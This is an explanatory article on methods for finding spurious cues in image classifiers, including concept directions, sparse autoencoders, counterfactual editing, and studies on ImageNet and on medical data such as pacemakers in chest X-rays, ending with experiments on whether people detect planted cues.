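The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a dataset through the network and look at the images that activate it most. If the top images for a neuron all contain a ruler, it probably detects rulers. A variant picks the images in which the neuron was most relevant to the predicted class, which connects the neuron more closely to the prediction.

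But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and several neurons may respond to the same thing. A network can also represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers therefore often look for a concept direction, a list of weights h with one number per neuron. The score of an image *x* is

s = h·a(*x*) = h₁a₁(*x*) + h₂a₂(*x*) + … + hₘaₘ(*x*),

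where a(*x*) is the list of activations in one layer and *m* is the number of neurons.

Suppose one neuron responds to both pacemakers and bright bone, and another responds only to bright bone. An X-ray with a pacemaker might have activations of (3, 1), and one with very bright bone might have (3, 3). The first neuron's activation is the same for both images, but the dot product of the activations with h = (1, −1) is 2 for the pacemaker image and 0 for the bright bone image.

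To find h, researchers usually train a linear classifier on activations from images with and without the cue, then use the classifier's weights as the direction. This direction works well for detecting the cue, but it may not match how the cue changes the activations. In the example, adding a pacemaker changes only the first neuron, so its effect is along (1, 0). To estimate that effect, Pahde and colleagues use a different formula, based on the covariance between the activations and the cue's labels.

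A high score means that the activations contain information about the cue, but the classifier may not use it. The TCAV test checks for this by computing the share of images whose logit would rise if the activations moved slightly along h. A share of 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Because TCAV counts only the direction of each change, it is a poor guide to the size. In a ResNet-50, Pahde and colleagues found that the share differed from 0.5 by only 0.17 for a dark circle they had added to skin images, but by 0.30 for a timestamp on bowel images and 0.33 for extra brightness in chest X-rays. Yet adding the circle to test images of every class lowered accuracy by 59 percentage points, more than either of the other cues did, although the tasks are not strictly comparable.

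Directions that come from labelled examples can only describe cues that somebody already knows. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small extra network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum,

a(*x*) ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

where the d's are fixed directions, b is a constant and *n* is larger than the number of neurons. Training minimises the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sizes of the z's. The penalty keeps most of them at zero, so each image has to be described with a few directions out of many. Ideally each direction then corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a ruler or a hair, and is easier to name than a neuron that mixes several. A person or another model still has to name the directions and test whether they affect the answer. Pahde and colleagues did not use sparse autoencoders in their experiments, but suggest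 them as a way to separate a cue from valid features that share its neurons.

### Searching ImageNet for cues

Singla and Feizi used single neurons to search for spurious cues in 232 of ImageNet's thousand classes. They started with a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial examples, whose neurons tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight in the class logit and kept the five neurons with the highest products.

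Five online workers judged each of 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. A neuron counted as spurious for a class if most of the workers thought it responded to the background or a separate object. The workers found 160 spurious pairs, spread across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

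Five images are a small sample, so the team checked whether the judgements held across the class's 65 training images that most activated each neuron. They showed workers heatmaps for the five images with the strongest activation in this group and the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%), most workers agreed that both sets of heatmaps focused on the same thing.

The team then added noise to the highlighted areas and tested an ordinary ResNet-50. For "drake", the male duck, its accuracy was 95.4% on clean images. Noise over any of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over any of the core areas, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious area lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core area. This comparison uses the extremes in each class,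 so it shows that heavy reliance on a spurious cue is possible, not that it is typical. On average, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the spurious areas as from noise on the core areas.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all thousand classes with a stricter criterion, counting a cue as harmful only if it could produce the class label without the object present. To find such cues, they took the activations of each class's training images and multiplied each activation by its weight in the class's logit. They then applied principal component analysis to find the directions along which these weighted activations vary most. The logit is a constant plus one contribution from each direction, so the directions can be ranked by how much they add.

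For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the program started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase the direction's contribution. It kept the ten directions whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher then marked a direction as spurious if the synthesised image mainly showed something other than the object, the top five training images all contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 directions, and a second person checked them and kept 322, in 233 classes.

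The hummingbird class shows that a cue can be harmful even when it appears in a minority of the training images. A bird feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs, and part of one in another 15%. The synthesised image showed a feeder and no bird. To test the cue on real photographs, the team searched a collection of nine million images, and Flickr where necessary, for pictures with feeders or red flowers but no hummingbird. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled the selected pictures "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was an available label. The classifiers also mistook graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

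These pictures are unedited, so noise or rough edges can't explain the mistakes. The team chose them, however, because the classifiers got them wrong, so they show that a cue can be enough to cause a mistake, but not how often this happens.

The team turned 100 of the cues into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures per cue. They used AUROC to measure how well each model's probabilities for a class separated real pictures of it from pictures with only the cue:

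| Model | Training images | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes | 0.943 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion captioned images, then 1,000 classes | 0.912 |

The ResNet-50's score is artificially low because the researchers used that network to find the cues and retrieve the pictures. The three versions of ConvNeXt-L allow a fairer comparison. The larger ImageNet has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds. Some classes, including "flagpole", which depended on American flags, were still strongly affected in networks first trained on the larger collection.

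An extension of Singla and Feizi's method to all of ImageNet found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found. The totals don't show which method is better, because the searches used different networks and the larger count included features that might never change a network's prediction. The extended search also missed the bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues think this is because the most important neurons for a class often respond to similar images, whereas the directions used in their own method have to differ from one another.

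### Known cues in medical data

Pahde and colleagues tested how well these methods find known cues in four medical datasets: 25,331 skin images, 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays, and 21,837 recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs). Some cues occurred naturally, and the team added others to a share of the training examples in one class, such as extra brightness in 10% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly.

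They searched in two ways. In one, they grouped the images by the relevance of the network's neurons. In the other, they grouped the neurons by the images for which they were relevant, then looked at what each unusual neuron responded to:

| Data | Cue | Grouping images | Grouping neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Ruler | Outlier group | Outlier neurons |
| Skin | Sticking plaster | Outlier group | Outlier neurons |
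| Skin | Dark circle (added) | Outlier groups | Outlier neurons |
| Bowel | Insertion tube | Group, but not an outlier | Related neurons |
| Bowel | Timestamp (added) | Outlier group | Related neurons |
| Chest | Pacemaker | Outlier group | Outlier neurons |
| Chest | Brightness (added) | Outlier group | Nothing recognisable |
| ECG | Static noise (added) | Group, but not an outlier | Outlier neurons |

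Brightness was easy to find among the images because the affected X-rays formed a clear group. It was harder to find among the neurons, since the top images for the relevant ones were X-rays with no common object to show a person what to look for. Brightness also has no particular location in an image, and the team didn't try to measure how much of the heatmap fell on it. Singla and Feizi likewise warn that their method may miss cues such as sex or race, which heatmaps may not be able to show.

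The static noise was hard to spot as an outlier because the team had added it to half of the ECGs from patients with thickened heart muscle, so using it was normal behaviour for the network on that class. Any search for unusual strategies can miss cues that are common enough, even though these cues matter most.

The researchers also looked for common strategies using PCX, a method that divides the images of a class into typical groups and lists the most relevant neurons for each. One group contained half of the ECGs and clearly depended on the noise. Another consisted of bowel images with the insertion tube. But PCX didn't isolate the pacemakers, which were spread over several groups. It also failed to find the timestamp in a vision transformer, although adding timestamps to all the test images cut that network's accuracy from 93% to 42%.

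Every cue in the table turned up with at least one method, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone without that knowledge would have to choose a method, a layer and a class, then interpret each unusual group. Some groups were also ambiguous. Some neurons that mattered for melanoma responded to a bluish tint, which the team treats as an image artefact. But dermatologists also regard blue areas within a mole as a possible sign of melanoma, so an expert would have to check whether the tint came from the lesion or the lighting. Pahde and colleagues point out that an outlier may be valid medical reasoning that is rarely needed.

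Once somebody has recognised a cue, a concept direction can find more examples of it. The team trained directions on X-rays with and without labelled pacemakers, then ranked new X-rays by their score s. The results depended heavily on the layer:

| Network and layer | AUROC, direction | Average precision, direction | Average precision, best single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
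| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-50, block 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, block 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, block 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, block 4 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Early layers mostly respond to edges and small patches of light and dark, which are found in ribs and cables as well as pacemakers. Only later layers combine them into something specific to a pacemaker, which probably explains why the early layers ranked so many other X-rays above those with pacemakers. Extra brightness can be detected without combining features, and layer 4 of VGG16 already detected it almost perfectly. For pacemakers, the best directions came from late layers, but not the last ones. Directions usually worked better than single neurons, but in the last block of the ResNet-50 one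 neuron detected pacemakers better than any direction did.

The ranking also revealed mistakes in the labels. Among the X-rays without a pacemaker label, the team looked at examples near the top 1% of scores and found pacemakers that the annotators had missed. They found unlabelled rulers and faint ink in the skin images the same way. They show examples but don't count the mistakes, so it isn't clear how many labels were wrong. Detecting an unlabelled pacemaker in the test set would have counted as an error, so the directions may be slightly better than their scores in the table. Correcting the labels and training the direction again should improve it, and the team recommends repeating this until the labels stop changing.

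### Automating the inspection

In all these searches, a person had to look at the candidates. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to reduce this work with a multimodal foundation model, a large general-purpose model that handles both images and text. The method represents what each neuron responds to as a list of numbers, with similar lists for neurons that have similar meanings. A developer can then search a network for neurons related to a concept, compare two networks, or trace a neuron to the training images behind it. Pahde and colleagues suggest using such tools to check for expected concepts and then examining whatever is left over, since a search by name finds only cues that somebody has thought of.

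*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to compare a classifier's explanations for individual images with a human description of what each class should depend on. To save computation, it checks only the training images on which the classifier is most certain, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and produce confident answers. This is a reasonable way to find images with a cue, but confidence alone doesn't distinguish good evidence from bad, since in the 95%/85% example the classifier is most certain when the cue and the core feature agree.

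*SPELUNKA* (2026) requires no manual inspection. To audit a vision-language model, it has other models caption images and propose features, then checks which features predict whether the audited model retrieves an image. It needs no labelled groups and often identified more predictive features than the methods it was compared with. Because it relies on captions, it is limited, like DEXTER, to cues that are easy to put into words.

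Automatically naming a feature also doesn't show whether the classifier is wrong to use it. An audit given only the images and the classifier could report the metal hardware in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' bone X-rays as a shortcut, although detecting it was part of the task.

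## The pacemaker as a cue for heart disease

A pacemaker is a small battery-powered device that keeps the heart from beating too slowly. On a chest X-ray it appears as a bright box near the collarbone, usually with one or two thin wires running down into the heart. The metal has sharp edges and an even brightness, while the border of the heart is often blurred or partly hidden. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect pacemakers with data from fewer than 1,000 patients, and the network reached an AUROC of 0.97.

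Doctors implant pacemakers to correct heart rhythm faults such as complete heart block, which affects around 24,000 patients a year in the UK, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enhanced ECG can spot patients at risk of dangerous ‘heart block’ condition*. A rhythm fault may not show on an X-ray, but many people who have one also have other heart disease. Leeds Hospitals Charity's *Innovative AI project aims to optimise heart failure screening programme* cites a local study in which a third of people with pacemakers had heart failure, a condition in which the heart can't pump blood around the body properly.

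Researchers disagree about how pacemakers relate to cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) write in *Mask of Truth* that the two can be correlated but have no causal link. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, describe a link that runs both ways, and cite reports of patients whose heart muscle weakened because of the pacing itself. Those reports make a causal link hard to rule out. But implanting a pacemaker does not immediately enlarge the heart, so the device is only a cue for cardiomegaly, while the heart's size is the core feature.

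The studies also use different labels. Most use cardiomegaly, which a radiologist judges from the heart's outline. Jabbour and colleagues used congestive heart failure, a diagnosis that also draws on symptoms and tests. Another team used a blood test for a hormone that rises in heart failure. None of these labels describes a patient's risk of future heart disease.

The evidence comes from heatmaps, internal features and edited images, and not from synthesised class images like the dumbbells with arms attached.

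### How many patients have one

The best-known experiment on pacemakers used X-rays from CheXpert, but the dataset's labels don't show how common pacemakers are. CheXpert has a single label, "support devices", for pacemakers, tubes and wires. In the version of the data used in *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025), that label applies to about 108,000 of roughly 200,000 images. Weng and colleagues, who ran the experiment, marked pacemakers by hand and don't report how common they are in the dataset.

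Two other groups of patients give a rough idea of how common these devices are. Jabbour and colleagues found pacemakers in 9% of patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, found a cardiac device in 10.1% of 1,020 X-rays with cardiomegaly. These X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and didn't include patients in intensive care.

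If 10% of patients with cardiomegaly have a device and, purely for illustration, 5% of other patients do, then seeing a device doubles the odds of cardiomegaly, and seeing none lowers them by about 5%. A classifier that used only this cue would have an AUROC of 0.525, hardly better than guessing.

At these rates, a pacemaker can barely change a classifier's overall score, but it can still distort the result for patients who have one. Researchers therefore either make the cue much more common in the training data or edit it in individual images.

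### Training sets in which the pacemaker matched the diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues made the cue more common. They had 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, and at least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays to judge whether heart failure was a cause. The team selected training patients so that the diagnosis matched one attribute exactly. In one training set, for example, all the patients with heart failure, and only those patients, were 63 or over. They tested the trained network on 111 patients among whom heart failure was unrelated to any of the attributes, and compared it with a network trained on unskewed data.

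Skewed training data lowered the AUROC for age, sex, body mass index and race, although the drop for age could have been due to chance. The same effect appeared in larger datasets with pneumonia as the label. In MIMIC-CXR, a perfect match between pneumonia and sex reduced the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53.

The pacemaker was the exception. When the team resampled the test patients many times, the network trained on skewed data did better than the other network in about 70% of the samples. Weng and colleagues cite this paper when they describe the pacemaker as a suspected shortcut. But the paper's abstract mentions pacemakers only as an example of how a skew might arise, and the team found no harm from that skew in its experiment.

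The experiment doesn't rule out the pacemaker as a shortcut either. The skewed training set contained only about 40 cases of heart failure, and the resulting network had an AUROC of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.67). A network that relied only on pacemakers would score about 0.5 on these test patients, and so would one that had learned nothing. Training without the skew gave no better result, so the shortage of cases explains the low score at least as well as the shortcut does.

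The network did much better when the team first trained it on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then retrained all its layers on the same data as before, in which heart failure and pacemakers matched perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.81 on patients for whom having a pacemaker was unrelated to heart failure. The same procedure gave only 0.71 when the skewed attribute was sex and 0.61 when it was body mass index. The confidence intervals are wide, but a score of 0.81 means that the network had mostly learned to recognise heart failure itself.

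### Heatmaps with and without the pacemaker

Sourget and colleagues found direct signs that a classifier used pacemakers in data nobody had skewed. They trained networks to detect five conditions, including cardiomegaly, on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and made heatmaps with SHAP. In an example with a pacemaker, patches over the device and patches over the heart both raised the probability of cardiomegaly, so the network was apparently using both.

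This is the most realistic evidence of the shortcut, because the link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly came from ordinary hospital records. However, the evidence consists of example images, and the paper doesn't report how many X-rays with pacemakers showed the effect or how often the device changed the classifier's answer.

The same study trained and tested networks on images with the lungs blacked out, or with everything except the lungs blacked out. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs. This is less concerning for cardiomegaly, because blacking out the exact shape of the lungs leaves the heart visible. A stricter version blacked out a rectangle around the lungs, which also covers the heart. Networks trained on these images still did better than chance on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, but what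 they had learned from the edges of the images transferred poorly to X-rays from the NIH collection. Their AUROC for cardiomegaly there was 0.54, compared with 0.72 for networks trained on full images.

These masking tests can't show how much the pacemaker contributed. The device sits near the collarbone and its wires run into the heart, so a mask may hide only part of it. The heatmaps for heavily masked images highlighted areas near the border for no visible reason.

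An August 2026 study appears to show the opposite behaviour. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, which reached an AUROC of 0.853 on 308 test images, and made heatmaps with Grad-CAM. In a patient with an enlarged heart and an implanted pacemaker or defibrillator, the heatmap stayed on the heart. The team suggests that the network relied on the heart's outline and not on devices.

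The dataset's design explains much of this. The team had matched patients with and without cardiomegaly on ten characteristics, including the type of cardiac device. Devices appeared in 10.1% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly and 9.6% of those without, so seeing one raised the odds of cardiomegaly by only about 5%, and the cue was of almost no use to the network. The heatmap is still mildly reassuring, because the network had previously trained on seven public collections, including CheXpert and PadChest, where it could have learned the link. But it is a coarse map of one patient, and the team describes its heatmaps as "hypothesis-generating evidence".

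Together, the two studies are consistent with the simple explanation that a network uses the pacemaker when doing so improves its predictions on the training data, and otherwise ignores it. They aren't a controlled comparison, though, since they used different images, labels and heatmap methods.

The 2026 study mainly aimed to check the labels in MIMIC-CXR, which, like CheXpert's, come from software that reads radiologists' reports. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 X-rays for the study and found an enlarged heart in 1,080. The software had labelled only 14 of these as cardiomegaly. In most of the other cases, the report had not mentioned the heart's size, and the software had labelled 979 of them "No Finding".

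Such labels record what a radiologist chose to write down. If radiologists comment on the heart's size more often when they see a pacemaker, the label will be linked to pacemakers even among patients whose hearts are equally large. This possible source of the correlation is unrelated to disease, and the audit didn't test for it. It would also affect the usual test sets, because their labels come from reports too.

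### Pushing a normal X-ray towards heart failure

An alternative to a heatmap is to change the picture until the prediction changes, then see what is different. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiographs in Congestive Heart Failure*, did this with a network that estimated B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that the heart releases. They treated a level above 100 nanograms per litre as a marker of heart failure. Their method had four parts:

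1. Train a generator on 96,099 X-rays without BNP results, so that it turns a list of 100 numbers into a realistic X-ray.
2. Train an encoder to do the reverse and turn an X-ray into 100 numbers.
3. Train a simple model to estimate BNP from those numbers, using 5,872 X-rays from patients who had taken the blood test.
4. Adjust the numbers for one patient until the estimated BNP reaches a chosen level, and have the generator draw the result.

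The model detected a BNP above 100 with an AUROC of 0.82. The team usually started with a patient whose estimated BNP was high and lowered the estimate, which showed what would have to change in the image for the model to rate the patient as healthy. Two doctors each examined 50 of these comparisons twice. They saw an enlarged heart shrink in 76.5% of the readings, compared with 32% for a model that the team had deliberately allowed to memorise its data.

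Seah and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with a normal X-ray of a 91-year-old man and raising the estimated BNP to 250, then 1,000, then 4,000. The heart in the image gradually grew and fluid appeared around the lungs. At 4,000, a dense spot appeared in the upper left of the chest. They identify the spot as a pacemaker and conclude that the model had learned the device as a sign of raised BNP.

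This is the closest equivalent to a synthesised class image for the pacemaker cue, since the program added the device to the picture of a patient who didn't have one. It supports the conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because the picture is only 128 by 128 pixels and shows one man. A BNP of 4,000 is also extreme, since half the patients in the training set had levels between 127 and 1,010. No pacemaker appeared at 1,000.

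The generator may also be responsible. It describes a whole chest with only 100 numbers, so it may use some of the same ones for large hearts and pacemakers, which often occur together. Raising those numbers to enlarge the heart would then add a pacemaker, even if the BNP model had learned only about the heart. Testing the model on two real X-rays that differed only in the pacemaker would distinguish between these explanations, but such pairs hardly exist.

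The method also showed that the model associated high BNP with low body mass, an unexpected feature that the doctors saw in 72.5% of readings. The team learned from the medical literature that obesity lowers BNP. Body mass is therefore evidence about the result of the blood test, but not about whether the heart is failing. A classifier that predicts its label from valid evidence can still mislead doctors who take the label to mean the disease.

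### Removing the pacemaker and keeping the heart

Weng and colleagues reversed the question. Instead of changing the diagnosis and looking for a pacemaker, they removed the pacemaker and checked whether the diagnosis changed. Their method, FastDiME, produces counterfactual images, which are copies that differ from the original in one respect. It uses a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove random noise from pictures. The starting point is

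*xₜ* = √*aₜ* · *x₀* + √(1 − *aₜ*) · ε,

where *x₀* is the original X-ray, ε is random noise, *xₜ* is the noisy version at step *t*, and *aₜ* falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. FastDiME then works backwards:

1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray, enough to blur details but not to erase the patient's anatomy. For the medical images this meant 160 of 400 possible steps.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate the noise in the current image, and subtract it to get a rough clean image.
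3. Show the rough image to a separate classifier that detects pacemakers, and compute how each pixel would have to change to make a pacemaker less likely. Add a penalty for moving away from the original.
4. Remove a little noise and shift the image in that direction.
5. In the second half of the process, compare the rough clean image with the original. Allow changes only where the two differ clearly, plus a margin around those places, and restore the original everywhere else.
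6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The second step saves most of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the rough image directly:

*x̄* = (*xₜ* − √(1 − *aₜ*) · ε̄) / √*aₜ*,

where ε̄ is the estimated noise. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.5, *aₜ* is 0.64 and the noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the model estimates the noise as 0.95, the rough value is (1.0 − 0.57)/0.8 = 0.54, close to the original.

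An earlier method, DiME, ran the rest of the denoising process at every step to get a clean image for the classifier. It took just over 12 hours to process 1,000 pictures of faces, while FastDiME took 46 minutes. FastDiME's rough images are blurry at first, so the mask in step 5 starts only halfway through.

The program derives the mask automatically from where it is already changing the image, and the mask can differ from one step to the next. On X-rays with pacemakers, the mask reduced the average difference between original and edited images by about a sixth.

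Weng and colleagues gave the original and the edited X-ray to a cardiomegaly classifier that had not been used in the editing, and compared the two probabilities. This comparison does not require the patient's diagnosis, because it only measures how much the predicted probability changes.

To check that the test measures reliance on the cue, the team applied it to classifiers from their three constructed training sets, in which pacemakers were far more common among patients with cardiomegaly than they naturally are. Each classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on 1,395 images. The balanced test set had 388 images, half of them with a pacemaker in each class:

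| Training images with cardiomegaly that had a pacemaker | AUROC, same mix as training | AUROC, balanced test set | Average change when a pacemaker was removed | Average change when one was added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The last two columns give changes in the probability of cardiomegaly. The drop of 0.40 is the average for X-rays that originally had a pacemaker, so a typical patient's probability might have gone from 0.8 to 0.4 with no change to the heart.

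The first classifier had learned to detect pacemakers and little else. Few, if any, of its training images without cardiomegaly must have contained a pacemaker, since otherwise pacemakers could not have separated the classes well enough to produce the figure of 0.98. With the 50% training set, removing or adding a pacemaker made almost no difference on average. The reliance measured by editing was therefore greater when the training data were more skewed, as it should be.

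The 75% classifier is the most informative because heart size was still useful for predicting cardiomegaly in its training data. If a quarter of its training images without cardiomegaly had a pacemaker, and the heart's appearance alone gives an AUROC of 0.73, then under standard statistical assumptions the best possible combination of the two cues would score about 0.84 on images like the training set and 0.64 on the balanced set. The network scored 0.80 on the first and 0.71 on the second. It seems to have used the pacemaker less than the training data would have justified, perhaps because the device covers so few pixels.

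The effect of editing a pacemaker varied considerably between images. The edit changed the 50% classifier's probability by 0.12 per image on average, ignoring the direction of the change. Since using pacemakers would not have helped that classifier, much of this change is probably a side effect of the editing. The average for the 75% classifier was only slightly higher, at 0.15. A large change in a single patient's result is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, and the average signed change over many patients is a better measure.

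The editing may also leave traces of the device. On 202 X-rays with pacemakers, it lowered the guiding classifier's predicted probability of a pacemaker by about 0.76 on average, whereas complete success would lower it by close to 1. Weng and colleagues note that the guidance stops once this classifier's prediction changes, even if a person could still see traces of the pacemaker. These traces could keep the cardiomegaly score up, so 0.40 may be an underestimate.

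Incomplete editing also makes it harder to compare cues. With the most skewed training data, removing a ruler from a skin image changed the diagnosis score by 0.15, while removing a chest drain changed the pneumothorax score by only 0.04. Adding a drain, with the same training data, changed it by 0.22. The editing shifted the guiding classifier's confidence much less for drains than for pacemakers, which may be why removing drains appeared to have so little effect.

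### Generators that delete both

An edited image is useful only if the rest of the picture stays the same. *PRISM* showed that this condition can easily fail with pacemakers. Kumar and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, on CheXpert. They turned each image's labels into a caption describing, for example, a chest X-ray showing pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. To edit an image, they changed its caption and had the generator redraw the image.

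Removing cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from the caption shrank the heart in the image and made the pacemaker disappear, but tubes and heart-monitoring stickers stayed. In a patient with both cardiomegaly and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), removing the effusion left the pacemaker in place. The captions mentioned only support devices in general, never pacemakers, so the generator must have learned the link between pacemakers and enlarged hearts from the images.

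Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing in a generator trained on about 170,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Both papers show selected pictures without reporting how often the pacemaker vanished. Still, the link appeared in data from two hospitals and was specific to one device and one condition.

These results from image generators show that the training images contain a link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly strong enough for a network to learn, but not that any diagnostic classifier uses it. They also show a problem with using edited images to test classifiers. If a program removes the pacemaker along with the cardiomegaly, the missing pacemaker may cause part of any fall in the classifier's score.

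The same problem could affect FastDiME in reverse. If removing a pacemaker also made the heart slightly smaller, the cardiomegaly score would correctly drop, but the test would wrongly indicate a shortcut. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They trained their pacemaker detector only on patients with disease, so that it couldn't use signs of disease to recognise the device, and they relied on the mask to keep changes local. But the mask is based on the changes the program makes, so it would not protect the heart if the program had already started altering it.

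The study's results for the 50% classifier provide a better safeguard. Pacemakers could not help this classifier, so any skill it had came from the rest of the image, presumably the heart above all. If the edits had noticeably shrunk the hearts, its probability of cardiomegaly should have fallen, but it rose by 0.01. All three classifiers were given the same edited images, so shrinking hearts are unlikely to explain the first classifier's drop of 0.40. However, the 50% classifier was only moderately accurate and might have missed a slight change. Measuring the width of the heart before and after editing would test this more directly.

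A device detector can also rely on a spurious correlation. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on CheXpert that kept reporting support devices after the generator had removed them. They think it had learned to infer devices from pleural effusion, because patients with effusions often have tubes. Using such a classifier to check an edit would wrongly indicate that the devices were still there. Some edits also had unrelated side effects, and in one case removing the devices made the patient look more female.

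### When a pacemaker is real evidence

Whether a classifier should use the pacemaker depends on what it is meant to detect. A classifier for cardiomegaly should assess the heart's size. Patients with pacemakers may be more likely to have enlarged hearts, but the heart's size is directly visible in the image, and a patient who has a pacemaker for a rhythm fault but a heart of normal size should get a normal result.

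The case is less clear for heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a correlation can be informative if it holds across hospitals and populations, such as the higher risk of pneumonia in older people. The link between pacemakers and heart failure may be of this kind, but it is weak. If a third of people with pacemakers have heart failure, a classifier that diagnosed it in everyone with a pacemaker would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

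The argument for using the pacemaker as a cue is strongest when the aim is to predict future events. Leeds Hospitals Charity reports that people with pacemakers are at higher risk of developing heart failure. A model that estimates who will need hospital treatment in the next few years would be less accurate if it ignored pacemakers, and its predictions can be useful even if the image doesn't show why the pacemaker was implanted.

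Even then, the cue stops working in some settings. About 4,500 people with pacemakers attend the Leeds hospitals for a yearly check, and the charity describes a project to screen them for heart failure. Everyone in such a clinic has a pacemaker, so the device can't help identify the patients who need treatment, and a classifier that relied on it would raise all their scores. The classifier would also score people with untreated heart disease too low, because they have no pacemaker, although they may have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

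Doctors may also count the pacemaker twice, because they usually know that a patient has one and already take it into account. Suppose having a pacemaker doubles the odds of heart failure, and the classifier's score already includes this. A doctor who doubles the odds again gets a fourfold increase, when the evidence supports only a twofold one. If the score is based only on the heart, the doctor can add what the pacemaker implies for that patient, including why it was implanted.

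## Whether people find a shortcut they were not told about

Many of the researchers who exposed shortcuts with these methods knew what they were looking for. Weng and colleagues chose the pacemaker before editing it out of any X-ray, and Pahde and colleagues had a list of the cues in their datasets. Someone checking a new classifier has no such list. To test whether the methods work without one, researchers plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and see whether a person or a program can find it.

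### The husky in the snow

The most famous planted cue is the snow in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. LIME hides parts of an image, records how the classifier's output changes and fits a simple linear rule to the results. To test it on people, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a linear classifier on features from one of Google's image networks. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

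The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations:

| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
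|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy because snow is hard to miss, both mistakes were consistent with it, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help. In the 95%/85% example, the cue would be wrong in one image in twenty, compared with one in five in this study. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

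### Heatmaps that highlight an unused cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used less obvious cues and included classifiers that ignored them. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background, each tied to a single class. For instance, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

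To confirm that a classifier relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the cue's class. They called a classifier "spurious" if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

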